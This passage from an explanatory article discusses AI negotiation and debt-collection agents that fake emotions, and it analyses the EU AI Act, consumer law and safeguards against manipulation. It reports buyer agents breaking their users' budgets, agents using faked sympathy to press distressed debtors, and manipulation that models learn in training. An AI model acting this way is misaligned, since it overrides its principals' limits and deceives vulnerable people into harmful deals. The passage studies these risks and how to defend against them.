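An agent may also break its user's limits. Luca and colleagues gave each buyer agent a budget in its prompt and told it to reject any higher price. They tracked deals above the buyer's budget or below the seller's cost, and report that violations varied between models. An instruction to stay within a budget is therefore weak protection for a user.

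### Is it wrong to fake an emotion?

Critics can call it a lie when an AI debt collector writes "I'm so sorry", because nobody has shown that it has the feeling it claims. Even if a language model's internal emotion patterns turned out to be feelings, an agent told to sound sorry would not be reporting them.

How much the lie matters depends on what the receiver wants to know. The bicycle seller wants to know whether the buyer will leave at $500. If she will, her agent's anger gives him accurate information about the price, even though it misleads him about the agent's feelings. The woman in debt may reveal her finances because she believes that somebody cares about her, so faked compassion can deceive her more seriously than faked anger deceives the seller.

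A common defence is that bargaining allows bluffing. In 1968 the business writer Albert Carr compared business to poker, where nobody calls a bluff dishonest because every player expects it. This defence is reasonable when two companies knowingly send emotional agents to negotiate a contract. It is much weaker in debt collection, where the debtor may not know that the agent's tone is a tactic and can't just walk away. It also doesn't excuse inventing a rival offer if the other side reasonably believes it.

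Disclosure helps with part of the problem. If the woman knows she is talking to a program, she won't think a person is angry with her or sorry for her. She may still respond to its tone, as people did when they knew a cooperative face belonged to a computer. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. She also won't learn from the label that the company chose a sympathetic tone because it increased repayments.

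People may be more willing to use tactics such as faking anger if an agent negotiates for them. Jang and Bottom's business students would have given up many points in a negotiation to avoid sending angry messages. The researchers did not ask whether the students would let a program send the messages instead. If they would, people's reluctance to fake anger will do less to limit the tactic once agents negotiate for them.

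### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited harmful manipulation since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
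3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A related prohibition covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Under the guidelines, such a situation can include temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness, so the woman may qualify on both grounds.

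If the agent used her panic to win the €150 plan, the company might break the law without meaning to. The guidelines cover manipulative techniques that a system learns in training, including deception it learns because it improves performance. They treat incidental manipulation more leniently if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

Significant harm might be the hardest condition to meet. Besides the size of the harm, the guidelines consider how vulnerable the person is, how long the harm lasts and how many people it affects, so even a shortfall of €30 a month could qualify. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

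The European Commission gives a similar example of manipulation, in which a system secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission considers it lawful persuasion when a system openly analyses customers' emotions to give them better support.

These prohibitions probably don't apply to most bargaining between agents, because they concern the behaviour of people. If a seller's agent gets a higher price from a buyer's agent by pleading hardship, it has not impaired any person's judgement, even though a person pays. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

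### Text, voices and faces

The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces, voices or typing rhythm. Under the guidelines, inferring emotion from the content of written text falls outside this definition.

The rules take effect on different dates. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Those rules will cover emotion recognition wherever the Act permits it. Since August 2026, organisations have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, according to *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, an article by the digital-policy project CADE.

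| What the collection company does | Position under the AI Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot to talk to the debtor | The system must let her know that it is an AI |
| Infers distress from her typed words | Not emotion recognition, but the manipulation rules apply |
| Infers distress from her voice or typing rhythm | The company must tell her, and high-risk rules follow on 2 December 2027 |
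| Infers its call-centre staff's anger from their voices | Prohibited since February 2025, with narrow exceptions |

Under the Act, the company must tell the woman about emotion recognition if it infers her emotions from her typing rhythm, but not if it analyses only her sentence about her job and her sleep, even though the sentence reveals more. Data protection law may still require the company to explain how it uses her messages.

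The prohibition on emotion recognition at work and in education also covers job applicants. An employer's agent therefore could not infer a candidate's emotions from her face while negotiating a salary, but it could infer them from her emails. It is less clear whether a company's buying agent could infer emotions from the face of a supplier's sales representative. She is at work, but the guidelines justify the prohibition by the unequal power between employers and workers, and the buyer is not her employer.

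### Consumer and debt-collection law

EU consumer law could be easier to use in the woman's case than the AI Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading and aggressive practices, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that it can apply to agencies that take over consumer debts. Authorities deciding whether a practice is aggressive consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. They don't have to prove significant harm, only that the practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision.

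In the United States, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors from harassing or misleading people over consumer debts. It mainly covers companies that collect debts for others, so a bank collecting its own loans often falls outside it. The Act was not designed for debts between businesses.

### Safeguards

Long and colleagues say that EmoDistill is suitable only for bounded negotiations between agents, with explicit goals, logging and limits on deployment, and that nobody should use it to manipulate people. They did not test these safeguards. If the agent negotiated only with other agents, the woman would not receive its messages, but her own agent could still give way and leave her owing €150 a month without having read the negotiation. The operator would also need a reliable way to tell whether a person or an agent was replying.

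Logs would be most useful if they recorded the emotions the agent inferred and displayed, as well as the final terms. An auditor could then compare debtors with similar debts and incomes, and check whether those the agent classified as distressed agreed to pay more.

A fixed limit outside the model would protect users better than an instruction in a prompt. If a payment system rejects anything above $450, the bicycle buyer's agent can't spend $480, however moving the seller's story is. But the limit wouldn't stop a sad story from persuading the agent to pay $450 when it could have paid $415, and its owner would lose $35. A collection company could use a similar rule to protect debtors, by blocking any plan that exceeds what they have left each month. The company would first have to find out that amount and verify it.

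The best evidence for any safeguard comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its average reply shrank from 294 words to 55, and it waited about 92 seconds instead of replying almost at once. Its advantage over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The slower AI was still as persuasive as those debaters, so a similar limit on a collection agent would not make it harmless. The limit lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments about twice as much as it lowered their sense that the AI understood them. It might therefore protect a debtor better against a flood of claims than against false sympathy.

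Giving debtors time to cancel might also help, since the effects of persuasion fade. But participants were not asked about their opinions again until at least five months later, so the results don't show whether two weeks would be long enough.
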